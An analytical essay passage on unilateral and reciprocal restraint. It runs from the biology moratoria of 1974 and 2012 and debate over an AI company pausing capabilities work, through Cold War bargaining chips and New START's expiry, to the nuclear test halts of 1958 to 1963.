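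In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues went further. They announced in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to *Science*, that they were deferring two kinds of experiment, and they asked scientists worldwide to join them. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology, to consider guidelines, and proposed an international meeting to discuss the risks.

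Berg later wrote that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists disliked it. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the danger, but that a few experiments should still wait. The general halt had lasted about seven months. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned similar principles into rules for the researchers it funded, and began to relax them within a few years.

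Influenza researchers organised another halt in January 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and critics feared an accident or a deliberate release. In *Pause on Avian Flu Transmission Research*, 39 scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days.

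The halt lasted a year. In January 2013, its organisers declared it over for laboratories in countries that had decided on their safety rules, but laboratories in the United States or with American funding had to wait for new American rules. From October 2014 to December 2017, the American government imposed a halt that did not depend on scientists' consent, by stopping its funding for some experiments that could make influenza and certain other viruses more dangerous.

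These pauses were closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma. Most of the scientists wanted to do the experiments safely and had little to gain by doing them a few months earlier. Losing a race to publish could hurt a career, but it wouldn't bankrupt a company or leave a country defenceless. The biotechnology industry barely existed in 1974. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique that November, and Genentech, the first major company to exploit it, was founded in 1976.

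Scientists also had little to gain from breaking the moratorium, because they usually have to publish an experiment to get credit for it, and publishing would have revealed the breach. Most of the leading laboratories also depended on a few public funders, which could punish them. A company or a weapons laboratory, however, can benefit from results that it keeps secret. Berg's claim that everyone complied can only apply to research that outsiders could see. The Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat at about the same time, partly to apply the new genetics to weapons.

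The biologists' restraint was also only partly unilateral. Many of the leading researchers signed the letters of 1974 and 2012, so each signer knew that some important competitors had stopped too. Berg's decision to put off his own experiment is a better example of stopping whatever others do. He made it because the experiment itself worried him and his colleagues.

### Asking other people to stop

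In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The girls could pass these changes on to their own children. The organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to make such changes until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate.

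In March 2019, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 others, including Berg, published *Adopt a Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* in *Nature*. They wanted governments to impose a fixed-term ban, perhaps five years long, on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. After that, each country could decide for itself but would first have to announce its plans and consult others. Laboratory research could continue if nobody implanted the embryos.

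The call did not produce a global moratorium. Some prominent scientists preferred to work out detailed standards for when heritable editing might be acceptable, and three months later a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, told *Nature* that he wanted to implant edited embryos. But many countries already banned the practice. In a survey published in 2020, Baylis and colleagues counted 75 that did and found none that expressly allowed it. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

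Berg and his colleagues had stopped their own recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Most of those who called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing in 2019 had no plans to do it themselves, so they gave up little, and their call was weak evidence of how dangerous they thought it was. The people they most needed to stop stood to gain fame or money from being first. Publicity was also less of a safeguard, because He Jiankui, who wanted recognition, revealed what he had done only after the gene-edited twin girls had been born.

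### When the careful stop and the careless go on

The main objection to stopping alone is that careful people are the most likely to do it, which leaves the technology in the hands of those who worry least about its dangers. Some AI developers use this argument to justify building systems they consider dangerous. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argues that a safety-conscious company should build the most powerful AI first so that it can set the norms for others, as Bau (2026) explains in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*.

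Suppose five companies are building a technology that could cause a global catastrophe. Four are careless, and each has a 5% chance of causing one. The fifth is careful and has a 1% chance. If these risks are independent, the total risk is

1 − 0.99 × 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 19.4%.

If the careful company stops and the others don't change, the total risk falls to 18.5%. But if its departure raises the risk from each of the others from 5% to more than about 5.24%, the total ends up higher than before it stopped. This could easily happen if the careless companies hire its staff or no longer feel pressure to match its safety precautions. If its departure instead frightens the others into reducing their risk to 4% each, the total falls to 15.1%. The direct benefit of the careful company's restraint is so small that the overall effect depends almost entirely on how the others react.

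The figures also show why the objection is weaker against some kinds of restraint. The United States didn't make Soviet biological weapons more dangerous by giving up its own in 1969, except perhaps by removing a threat of retaliation that US officials thought nearly worthless. The objection is strongest when a careful developer's lead gives it real influence over the others.

*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a 2026 essay, disputes that a careful leader makes much difference. In the discussion that follows it, its author argues that if alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) is easy enough for a capable AI to solve, any company in the lead will solve it, because none wants to lose control of its own system, and that if alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter which company fails. This leaves out the case where a careful company would succeed and a careless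 one would fail, which is when being ahead matters most.

### A halt as an alarm

The essay's main point is that stopping would change what governments and competitors do. Its author was answering a post in which, on his reading, Anthropic argued that a pause was needed but that it couldn't pause alone because less cautious developers would carry on. He proposes that Anthropic stop improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders check that it has done so, and ask its competitors to join. He thinks this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders have said they would stop if others did, and that slower rivals would be unlikely to catch up in that time.

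He cites the reaction to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from general release, after which the head of Germany's information security agency called for a national AI safety institute. This is some evidence that a company's restraint can get governments' attention. But people in the discussion replied that Mythos's hacking ability was a specific danger that outsiders could easily understand, whereas a pause over a vaguer fear of losing control might look like arrogance or a publicity stunt. Some governments may also have been reacting to the model's abilities rather than to the decision to withhold it.

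A fictional news report published online on 1 April 2026 imagines a longer halt, in which Anthropic stops training new models indefinitely and without conditions because its safety methods no longer seem adequate. AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in market value within two days. Five governments call for emergency negotiations, China expresses concern, and an American bill to halt data centre construction gains supporters. OpenAI's chief executive praises the decision and Google DeepMind says it takes the matter seriously, but both keep building.

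The story is a scenario, not evidence that any of this would happen. Its author defended it as a reply to the claim that a unilateral pause would achieve nothing, and thought the chance of adequate laws was below 50% even if governments seriously tried to pass them. Readers found the speed of the governments' response implausible and noticed that the imagined company never shows anyone what frightened it. One reader suggested that a real company should first try every available fix, then have outside experts review its evidence, and then show other developers that their own systems had the same problem.

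Berg's letter named the experiments that worried its signers, explained why, and proposed a meeting to decide what should happen next. Its readers were scientists who could judge the danger for themselves. An AI company would have to persuade politicians and investors who can't judge it, as well as competitors with a strong reason to disagree.

Warnings can also become less persuasive. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. When Anthropic revived the idea on 4 June 2026, the Internet Governance Project replied in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) that humans were still around three years after the letter. Their survival isn't a good test of a warning about systems that nobody had yet built, but many people will judge a new warning by whether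 the last one seemed justified.

An advocate of stopping first could answer that the 2023 letter mostly asked other people to stop. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. A company that gave up its own lead would be much harder to dismiss. But if it resumed work after three months with little to show for it, its next warning would be less convincing. This is why some people in the discussion wanted Anthropic to wait until researchers at more companies shared its concerns. The risk of waiting is that a company saving its one convincing warning for the right moment can always find a reason to keep building.

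## Did weapons built or kept for trade bring treaties?

A government that has already stopped building a weapon can't offer to stop in exchange for concessions. People who think governments should bargain before stopping cite the Cold War, when the United States several times began building weapons that a treaty with the Soviet Union then limited or banned. Cooper's examples are the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and START in 1991. He credits all three partly to the dual-track approach, in which a state prepares to deploy a weapon while offering a treaty that would make deployment unnecessary. He calls this evidence circumstantial, and each treaty has at least one other plausible explanation.

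### Safeguard and the 1972 treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming warheads. The freeze that Lyndon Johnson proposed in 1967 would also have made both countries give up such defences. The Soviet Union, which was building one around Moscow, refused. Johnson's administration then went ahead with Sentinel, an American system to protect cities. The administration also developed MIRVs, warheads that share one missile and separate to hit different targets. They can overwhelm a defence by giving it too much to shoot at.

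In June 1968, the Senate voted to fund the Sentinel missile defence system. Three days later, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said his government was ready to discuss limits on missiles and missile defences. Supporters of bargaining chips have often cited this sequence, but the Politburo would have had very little time to reverse a policy in response to the vote. Both governments were also about to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which committed them to negotiate over their own arsenals.

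Richard Nixon renamed the system Safeguard in 1969 and moved its main task from defending cities to defending missile and bomber bases. The army historian Sharon Watkins Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, adds that it was meant to stop a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch. The administration also argued that Safeguard would give American negotiators leverage in the coming Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

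Opponents in the Senate thought that Safeguard wouldn't work and would speed up the arms race. On 6 August 1969, the Senate voted 89 to 11 against an amendment that would have stopped even research on the system, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. A narrower amendment against Safeguard split the Senate 50–50, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote to defeat it. During the debate, one senator asked which result would most help negotiations with Moscow. He said he was sure that every colleague had found an answer supporting his own position, according to the Congressional Record. A year later, the Senate voted only 52 to 47 to keep $322.2 million for additional sites.

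These votes made Safeguard an unreliable bargaining chip, because Soviet leaders could have waited for Congress to cancel it. Instead, they signed a treaty in May 1972 that limited each country to two ABM sites, with 100 interceptors at each site. It also banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air or in space, according to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The United States gave up most of the dozen sites it had planned. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow but gave up the option of defending the whole country.

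The rival explanation is that Soviet leaders had come to want ABM limits anyway. In 1970, American negotiators proposed limiting ABM systems to the two capitals. Kissinger apparently expected a refusal, but according to the National Security Archive, Soviet leaders had already turned against an ABM race. They accepted the proposal, so they probably hadn't needed much persuading. The United States then backed away from the offer, partly because Congress would pay only for a few sites to defend missiles.

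Safeguard may have done more to win limits on offensive missiles. By 1971, Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on defences alone, but Nixon insisted on covering offensive missiles too. *Nixon and Arms Control*, a collection of transcripts from his secret recordings that spring, explains that the talks produced a second agreement freezing certain offensive forces for five years. The freeze was a real Soviet concession, because the Soviet Union was still adding missile launchers and the United States wasn't. But it was loose, since it let the Soviet Union finish launchers already under construction and didn't limit MIRVs.

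Cooper thinks MIRVs helped persuade Moscow to accept limits on defences. But the United States kept its MIRVs after the treaty had removed much of the reason for having them, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1975. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. By the end of the decade, American officials feared that these missiles could destroy most American missiles in their silos, and this became a main argument for the next American build-up. Even if MIRVs helped bring about one treaty, they also created much of the problem that START had to solve. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center working paper, calls the American policy the "MIRV mistake".

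### Missiles for Europe

In 1976, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. NATO had no comparable missile on land in Europe, and its members feared that an American president might not risk American cities to answer an attack on Western Europe. On 12 December 1979, they agreed to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe that could hit the Soviet Union, starting in 1983, which left time to negotiate equal limits.

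The Soviet government at first refused to talk but changed its mind within a year, and formal negotiations began in late 1981. Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this kind. The Soviet government refused, hoping that protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment. In 1982, the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise under which the United States would have given up its fast Pershing II missiles and kept a limited number of slower cruise missiles. Both governments rejected it.

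The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. In January 1985, with the deployment well advanced, Gromyko and the American secretary of state, George Shultz, agreed to start new talks. The two countries signed a treaty in December 1987 that banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

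American officials Cooper interviewed believed deployment had been decisive. Elaine Bunn, who worked on the negotiations, thought the Soviet Union would not have signed without it. Ronald Lehman, then on the National Security Council staff, remembered Soviet negotiators becoming serious in 1985 once they realised they had failed to divide NATO. These officials saw the change in Soviet behaviour at first hand, but they had to guess at the reasons for it, and they had spent years defending the policy they credited.

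Other analysts think the decisive change was in Moscow. Amy Woolf, a former analyst for Congress, and Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, point to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985 and wanted to reform the economy and improve relations with the West. Cooper replies that the Soviet Union agreed to resume talks two months before Gorbachev took power. He also suggests that the cost of the arms race may have helped bring Gorbachev to power, but notes that some recent scholarship doubts that this cost caused the Soviet economic collapse.

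The date is strong evidence against crediting Gorbachev with the Soviet return to the negotiating table. It is weaker evidence about why the treaty was reached, because a government can attend talks for years without conceding anything. The Soviet Union had another reason to return in 1985, since the new talks covered space weapons, which it badly wanted to limit.

The payoffs used earlier help to separate the two explanations. While only the Soviet Union had such missiles in Europe, it was racing alone, which in the prisoner's dilemma gave it 4 points and NATO 0. Once NATO deployed its own, both sides were racing and got 1 point each. The treaty gave each side 3. A Soviet leader with these payoffs would not have swapped 4 points for 3, so he would have signed only after NATO had deployed, or once he was sure that it would. A leader with the payoffs of the assurance game who trusted NATO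 would have given up the SS-20s whether or not NATO deployed anything.

There is evidence that Gorbachev was closer to the second kind of leader. He agreed to cut more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and he accepted inspections that earlier Soviet governments had refused. He also included the SS-23, which the Soviet military said had too short a range for the treaty to cover. NATO gave nothing in return for his troop cuts of 1988. But he wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed a pistol from his country's head, by which he meant the Pershing II. Its deployment may therefore have given a leader who already wanted to cut missiles a good argument against his own generals.

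From the Soviet side, the same history shows the risk of building first. The SS-20s won no worthwhile Western concession. They provoked a deployment that put Soviet command centres within a few minutes' flight of American missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually had to scrap every SS-20. NATO got a treaty by building up in response, but the Soviet Union's earlier build-up had led to an arms race.

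### A shield that Reagan would not trade

In March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research defences against ballistic missiles, including defences based in space. Some of his officials hoped to trade it for cuts in Soviet missiles, but Reagan wanted to build the defences because he thought they could one day make nuclear weapons obsolete.

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev tried to trade nuclear cuts for limits on SDI. He and Reagan agreed in principle to halve their long-range nuclear forces and discussed abolishing them within ten years, but Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI research to the laboratory for that decade. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. SDI had drawn an extraordinary Soviet offer, as a bargaining chip should, but Reagan valued the program more than anything Gorbachev could give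 in return.

In February 1987, Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In 1989, his government dropped the same demand in the talks on long-range forces, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed START in July 1991. Both treaties therefore came after the Soviet Union had given up trying to trade concessions for limits on SDI.

Cooper thinks fear of SDI still gave the United States leverage, because a working defence could have cancelled the Soviet advantage in large missiles. But this fear could just as well have made Soviet leaders keep their missiles, because a defence works better against a smaller force. In the 1960s, Johnson's administration rejected a Soviet proposal for equal cuts partly for this reason. Soviet leaders agreed to deep cuts after Soviet scientists had argued that decoys and other countermeasures would cost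 much less than the shield, and after Congress had begun to limit SDI's budget.

Reagan's missiles were more ordinary bargaining chips. The Soviet Union had heavy missiles with many warheads and was introducing mobile ones. The United States developed the truck-borne Midgetman and the ten-warhead MX, which it planned to put on trains. Reagan told Congress in 1983 that the MX was the key to arms reduction. START cut Soviet heavy missiles by half and limited mobile ones, and the United States cancelled the Midgetman and the plan to put the MX on trains.

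According to Cooper, the chief Soviet negotiator privately admitted to his American counterpart that economic worries had increased the pressure on Moscow. His admission is better evidence of leverage than American recollections are, because it came from the side that conceded. It also supports the rival explanation, since a government short of money has reason to cut its forces whatever its opponent builds. The United States didn't trade away the MX, but put 50 in fixed silos, and the Air Force retired the last one in 2005.

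### How each side changed its mind about a freeze

According to Cooper, the two governments swapped nearly all of their positions between 1967 and the early 1980s, including whether to propose a freeze.

| | 1967 | Early 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead in nuclear forces | United States | Soviet Union |
| Thought to be pulling ahead in missile defence | Soviet Union | United States |
| Supported a freeze | United States | Soviet Union |
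| Wanted equal, lower levels and no limits on missile defence | Soviet Union | United States |

The reversal is good evidence that governments that are behind but expect to catch up will refuse to lock in their disadvantage. It would be hard to explain by greater Soviet hostility to arms control alone. China's refusal to negotiate also fits this pattern.

An important exception to the pattern came in 1972, when Nixon accepted a freeze that left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based long-range missiles to the United States' 1,054. He could accept it because the United States had no plans to build more launchers and was ahead in bombers and MIRVs. Which side is behind therefore depends on what one counts. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons in total, but the United States still had more long-range warheads by most counts. This is one reason the American freeze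 movement thought the two sides were close enough in strength to freeze their arsenals.

The reversal also does not show that catching up leads to a treaty. The Soviet Union negotiated once it had caught up in the 1970s, but it also kept building, and according to Cooper it was pulling ahead by the end of the decade. A state that refuses to stop building while it is behind may also refuse once it is ahead, because it then has a lead to protect.

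### Cruise missiles, the B-1 and the neutron bomb

The long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft with a nuclear warhead, is the best-known example of a bargaining chip that its owner became reluctant to trade. In 1973, Kissinger encouraged the Pentagon to develop these missiles, partly so that he could trade them in the next round of SALT. The armed services had shown limited interest until then, but they resisted restrictions once they saw how cheap and accurate the missiles could be. Kissinger later complained that he hadn't foreseen this. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed the air-launched version and deferred a decision on the others, restricting them only until the end of 1981.

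The ground-launched cruise missile was eventually traded away. It made up 464 of the 572 missiles that NATO planned to deploy in Europe, and the 1987 treaty abolished it. The air-launched version is still in service, and the new sea-launched missile that Cooper wants as leverage is a descendant of the one Kissinger promoted. A bargaining chip that fails in one negotiation may succeed in a later one, but by then it may have gained supporters and led to several new weapons.

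Jimmy Carter tried the opposite policy in June 1977, when he cancelled the B-1, a new long-range bomber, without asking Moscow for anything. Moscow gave nothing identifiable in return. Critics said he had given up a bargaining chip during the SALT negotiations, but the B-1 had won him little before then. Soviet leaders had flatly rejected his proposal for deep cuts that March. The cancellation was also a doubtful act of restraint, because Carter chose to put cruise missiles on older B-52 bombers instead. A Soviet planner could reasonably have seen this as a cheaper way to do the same job. Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981.

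The neutron bomb is a better test. It was a small nuclear warhead that released more of its energy as radiation, which made it useful against tank crews. NATO wanted it because the Soviet Union had many more tanks. In early 1978, American officials and their allies were preparing an offer much like the one they made the following year. The United States would produce the warheads but keep them out of Europe if the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20. In April, Carter instead put off production and said his final decision would depend on Soviet restraint.

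Later that month, Leonid Brezhnev promised that the Soviet Union wouldn't produce neutron weapons unless the United States did. The promise matched Carter's restraint, but Brezhnev gave up almost nothing by making it, since a country with more tanks than its enemy has little use for an anti-tank weapon. The Soviet Union also kept deploying the SS-20 missile. An advocate of bargaining chips can fairly conclude that Carter gave up his best offer for a worthless promise.

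In 1979 NATO faced the same opponent and the same missile, the SS-20, and this time it held firm and eventually got rid of the missile. But the Soviet government that had ignored Carter's deferral also refused to give up its SS-20s in return for cancelling NATO's deployment, and it walked out of the talks when the deployment began. Brezhnev might well have refused to trade them for the neutron bomb too, even if Carter had produced it. The deferral's clearest effect was on NATO. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, had taken a political risk to support the weapon and felt that Carter had abandoned him. The wish to repair this damage made the allies more determined in 1979.

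### After New START

New START had limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. When it expired on 5 February 2026, it became legal for the United States to follow Cooper's advice and add 25 to 50 warheads. Donald Trump declined a Russian proposal to keep the limits for another year and called for a new treaty, which he wanted China to join.

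Adding warheads would not have been difficult. The American land-based missile, the Minuteman III, carries one warhead but can carry up to three, according to TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*. Putting two more on each of 25 missiles would supply Cooper's 50. Submarines could also carry more. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that each of the 14 American missile submarines carries 20 missiles instead of the original 24, and that the 12 usually in operation carry about 1,000 warheads in total. Filling the four empty tubes on each of those 12 submarines at the same average load would add about 200.

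The Air Force said it was ready to put more warheads on its missiles if directed, TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable* reported, and the head of the command in charge of nuclear forces said the decision was the president's. No such decision was public by late October, when Kyle Balzer's *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) argued that the administration would be right to add the warheads. In September, however, defence officials had previewed a push for new tactical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Two Democratic senators asked for a classified briefing on any such plans and on the administration's review of nuclear strategy in a letter of 24 November, Defense Daily reported.

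Americans disagreed about whether more warheads would bring leverage. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiations on New START, told the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead if both countries began adding warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. A threat to add warheads is a poor bargaining chip if the rival can add them faster, at least at first. Balzer thought the case for adding warheads had grown stronger, and drew on how America's adversaries assess missiles with several warheads.

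Russia's interest in talks faded during the year. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both governments saw a need to begin talks quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). By August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. The two governments also disagreed about which countries should take part. Washington wanted to include China, and Moscow replied that a wider treaty would have to cover Britain and France.

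China repeated in February that its forces were too small for it to join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". Shaun Tandon's *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (2026) cites an estimate that China has at least 600 warheads and has been adding about 100 a year since 2023. Trump predicted in October that China would catch up within five years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes nucléaires* (2026). At the current rate, China would have about 1,100 warheads by then, fewer than the United States has deployed and far fewer than it has in total. If Chinese leaders wait until they are level before negotiating, as they say they will, they will need to keep building for many years.

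On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons but announced no agreement on limits, Taejun Kang reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. China still wanted the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepted any limits.

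These events don't test Cooper's plan, because the United States neither carried it out nor clearly renounced it. They are slight evidence against the idea that China will discuss nuclear weapons only after an American build-up, since Xi came to Shenzhen without one. But agreeing to talk about risks is a much smaller concession for China than accepting a ceiling on its arsenal.

### Telling leverage from coincidence

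The United States was building or modernising some nuclear weapon throughout 1967 to 1991. Any treaty signed in those years would have followed an American build-up, whether or not the build-up caused it. Cooper's three successes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, particularly if he chose them because they ended in treaties.

Suppose a treaty follows a build-up within ten years 60% of the time if leverage works, and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Someone who starts out 50% confident that leverage works, and then sees three build-ups that all led to treaties, should become 77% confident if the cases were chosen without knowing how they would end. Learning of two build-ups that brought no treaty should then lower that confidence to 60%. If the three cases were picked because they ended in treaties, confidence should have stayed at 50%. A fair test would list every major weapons programme,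 including the American bombers and missiles of the 1950s and the Soviet SS-20, and count how many brought a treaty.

Comparing a government's answers to similar offers under the same leaders would also help. On this test, the 1972 treaty is stronger evidence for leverage than the 1987 one. Brezhnev was in power both when the Soviet Union refused to limit missile defences in 1967 and when it agreed to in 1972, so a change of leader can't explain the difference. New technology could still explain it, because MIRVs had made defences less useful to everyone. Moscow refused to give up all its intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and agreed to in 1987, but by then it had a new leader and American missiles were within range of Soviet territory.

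The content of a government's concessions can be as revealing as their timing. Leverage should win concessions mainly on weapons that the other side has matched or threatens to match. A leader who also makes concessions where his rival has nothing to trade, as Gorbachev did with his troop cuts, has probably changed his aims. Records of private discussions would be better evidence, especially if they showed leaders preparing to refuse a deal and then accepting it because of a particular deployment. Public statements are less reliable because leaders who yield to pressure usually say they acted for peace.

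Future cases allow a cleaner test, because people can write down their predictions in advance. Before the United States adds any warheads, supporters of bargaining chips could say which concession they expect from Russia or China, and by what date, and sceptics could say what they expect if it adds none. One useful prediction would be that within three years China will offer to discuss a ceiling. Another promise of dialogue would be a poor test, because the three leaders have already made one without any new American warheads.

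## Did rivals answer halts in nuclear testing?

Halts in nuclear testing can be compared more closely than weapons programmes can, because a few governments offered each other much the same measure several times between 1958 and 1996. Test explosions show designers whether a new warhead works. A state that stops testing can keep producing its existing warheads, but it will have less confidence in new designs.

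### The halt of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had finished its largest series of tests days earlier, and the United States was about to begin one. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), Dwight Eisenhower complained that the Soviet government had promised in bold headlines not to test again, then added in small type that it might if the American series went ahead. The United States went ahead with its series, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn.

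Eisenhower had also suggested that experts from both sides study how to detect tests. They met in Geneva that summer and agreed that a control system was feasible. In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union tested. He would extend the halt a year at a time, but only if inspectors were at work and the two sides were making progress on wider arms control.

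The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October 1958, when the talks opened. The Soviet Union carried out a few more tests, the last on 3 November. On 7 November, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would still not test for the time being. None of the three countries tested again for almost three years. If Eisenhower had responded with tests of his own, as a strict tit-for-tat player would, the halt might have ended in its second week.

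The inspection system was never set up. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* from late 1959, the Geneva experts had judged its ability to monitor underground tests largely from a single explosion. Later American tests suggested that they had been too optimistic. Eisenhower let the formal halt expire that December. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, he said the United States was free to test again but would announce any resumption in advance. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. After that, the halt had no end date or inspectors, and each side could interpret its own promise. France, which had made no promise to halt testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

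On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. In October, it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. American officials concluded that the Soviet Union had probably been preparing the logistics since the spring and had worked hard on new designs since 1958, according to *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of American diplomatic records. The United States tested underground within about two weeks of the first Soviet test but didn't resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962.

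The Soviet resumption of testing was an example of breakout, the sudden abandonment of a limit to gain a lead. Whether the Soviet Union also broke its word is less clear, because France had tested and the United States had declared itself free to resume testing. But Soviet diplomats had been negotiating a permanent ban while their colleagues prepared the tests, and that damaged trust more than the explosions did. John F. Kennedy decided against another halt without inspection. One of his reasons, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *The President's Speech*, was that scientists can't be expected to keep preparing tests that may never take place. A government that can order its laboratories to stay ready loses less by halting than one whose scientists can leave for other work.

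### Kennedy's promise of June 1963

In January 1963, Kennedy postponed some underground tests while diplomats talked, but said in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) that he would not accept another indefinite moratorium. On 10 June, he announced one for atmospheric tests only, saying in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would not carry them out as long as other countries did not.

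Kennedy's promise depended on others doing the same, but he put it into effect before anyone had accepted it. The first Soviet test would have released him from it, so he risked holding back alone only until then.

According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev responded five days after the speech by ordering a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. Neither side tested in the atmosphere. Negotiators from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met in Moscow on 15 July, and on 5 August their governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

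The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on how to check them. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, so cheating would almost certainly be caught without inspectors. But American officials thought that seismic signals alone could not distinguish many underground explosions from earthquakes, so they wanted a limited number of on-site inspections each year. *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a history from the American arms control agency, records the Soviet reply that each country's own instruments were enough. According to Goodby, Moscow also thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in testing underground.

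The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these events "the Kennedy experiment". He thought each conciliatory step led to another until the process went further than Washington wanted. By the autumn, West Germany was objecting, an election year was approaching, and Soviet leaders had begun to propose their own steps, which the administration would have had to match or refuse. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), thinks Etzioni ended his account too early, because the two governments went on to make reciprocal cuts in defence budgets and in the production of material for bombs under Lyndon Johnson.

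Kennedy's speech was a weak test of GRIT, however. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Bunn says that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Both may be right, and a rival's response to a first step is informative even if nobody planned a second. The timing is a bigger problem for Etzioni's reading. AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* notes that Kennedy used the same speech to announce that Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed to talks in Moscow. The talks can't have been a reply to Kennedy's promise, because Khrushchev agreed to them before he heard it.

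The first steps also required little sacrifice. Both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962, so Kennedy gave up no tests he was about to carry out. Khrushchev gave up bombers when his country was already relying mainly on missiles.

Khrushchev had twice refused similar terms. Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a halt to atmospheric tests in September 1961, when the Soviet series had just begun, and a treaty limited to the atmosphere, space and the sea in August 1962. Khrushchev may have changed his mind in 1963 because of Kennedy's speech, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both men in October 1962, the Soviet Union had completed its tests, and its quarrel with China had become much worse. The speech probably made it easier for Khrushchev to sign a treaty that he had other reasons to want.

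The treaty greatly reduced fallout. It also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons somewhat by making tests more expensive, according to a historian quoted by the Nuclear Museum. But it did little to slow the arms race, because both sides moved their tests underground and carried out most of their nuclear explosions after signing it. The New York Review of Books (1970) cited it as the outstanding example of disarmament talks as a "theater of delusion". Some underground explosions leaked radioactive gas across borders. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two governments mostly kept quiet in public about these possible breaches.

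### Gorbachev's nineteen months

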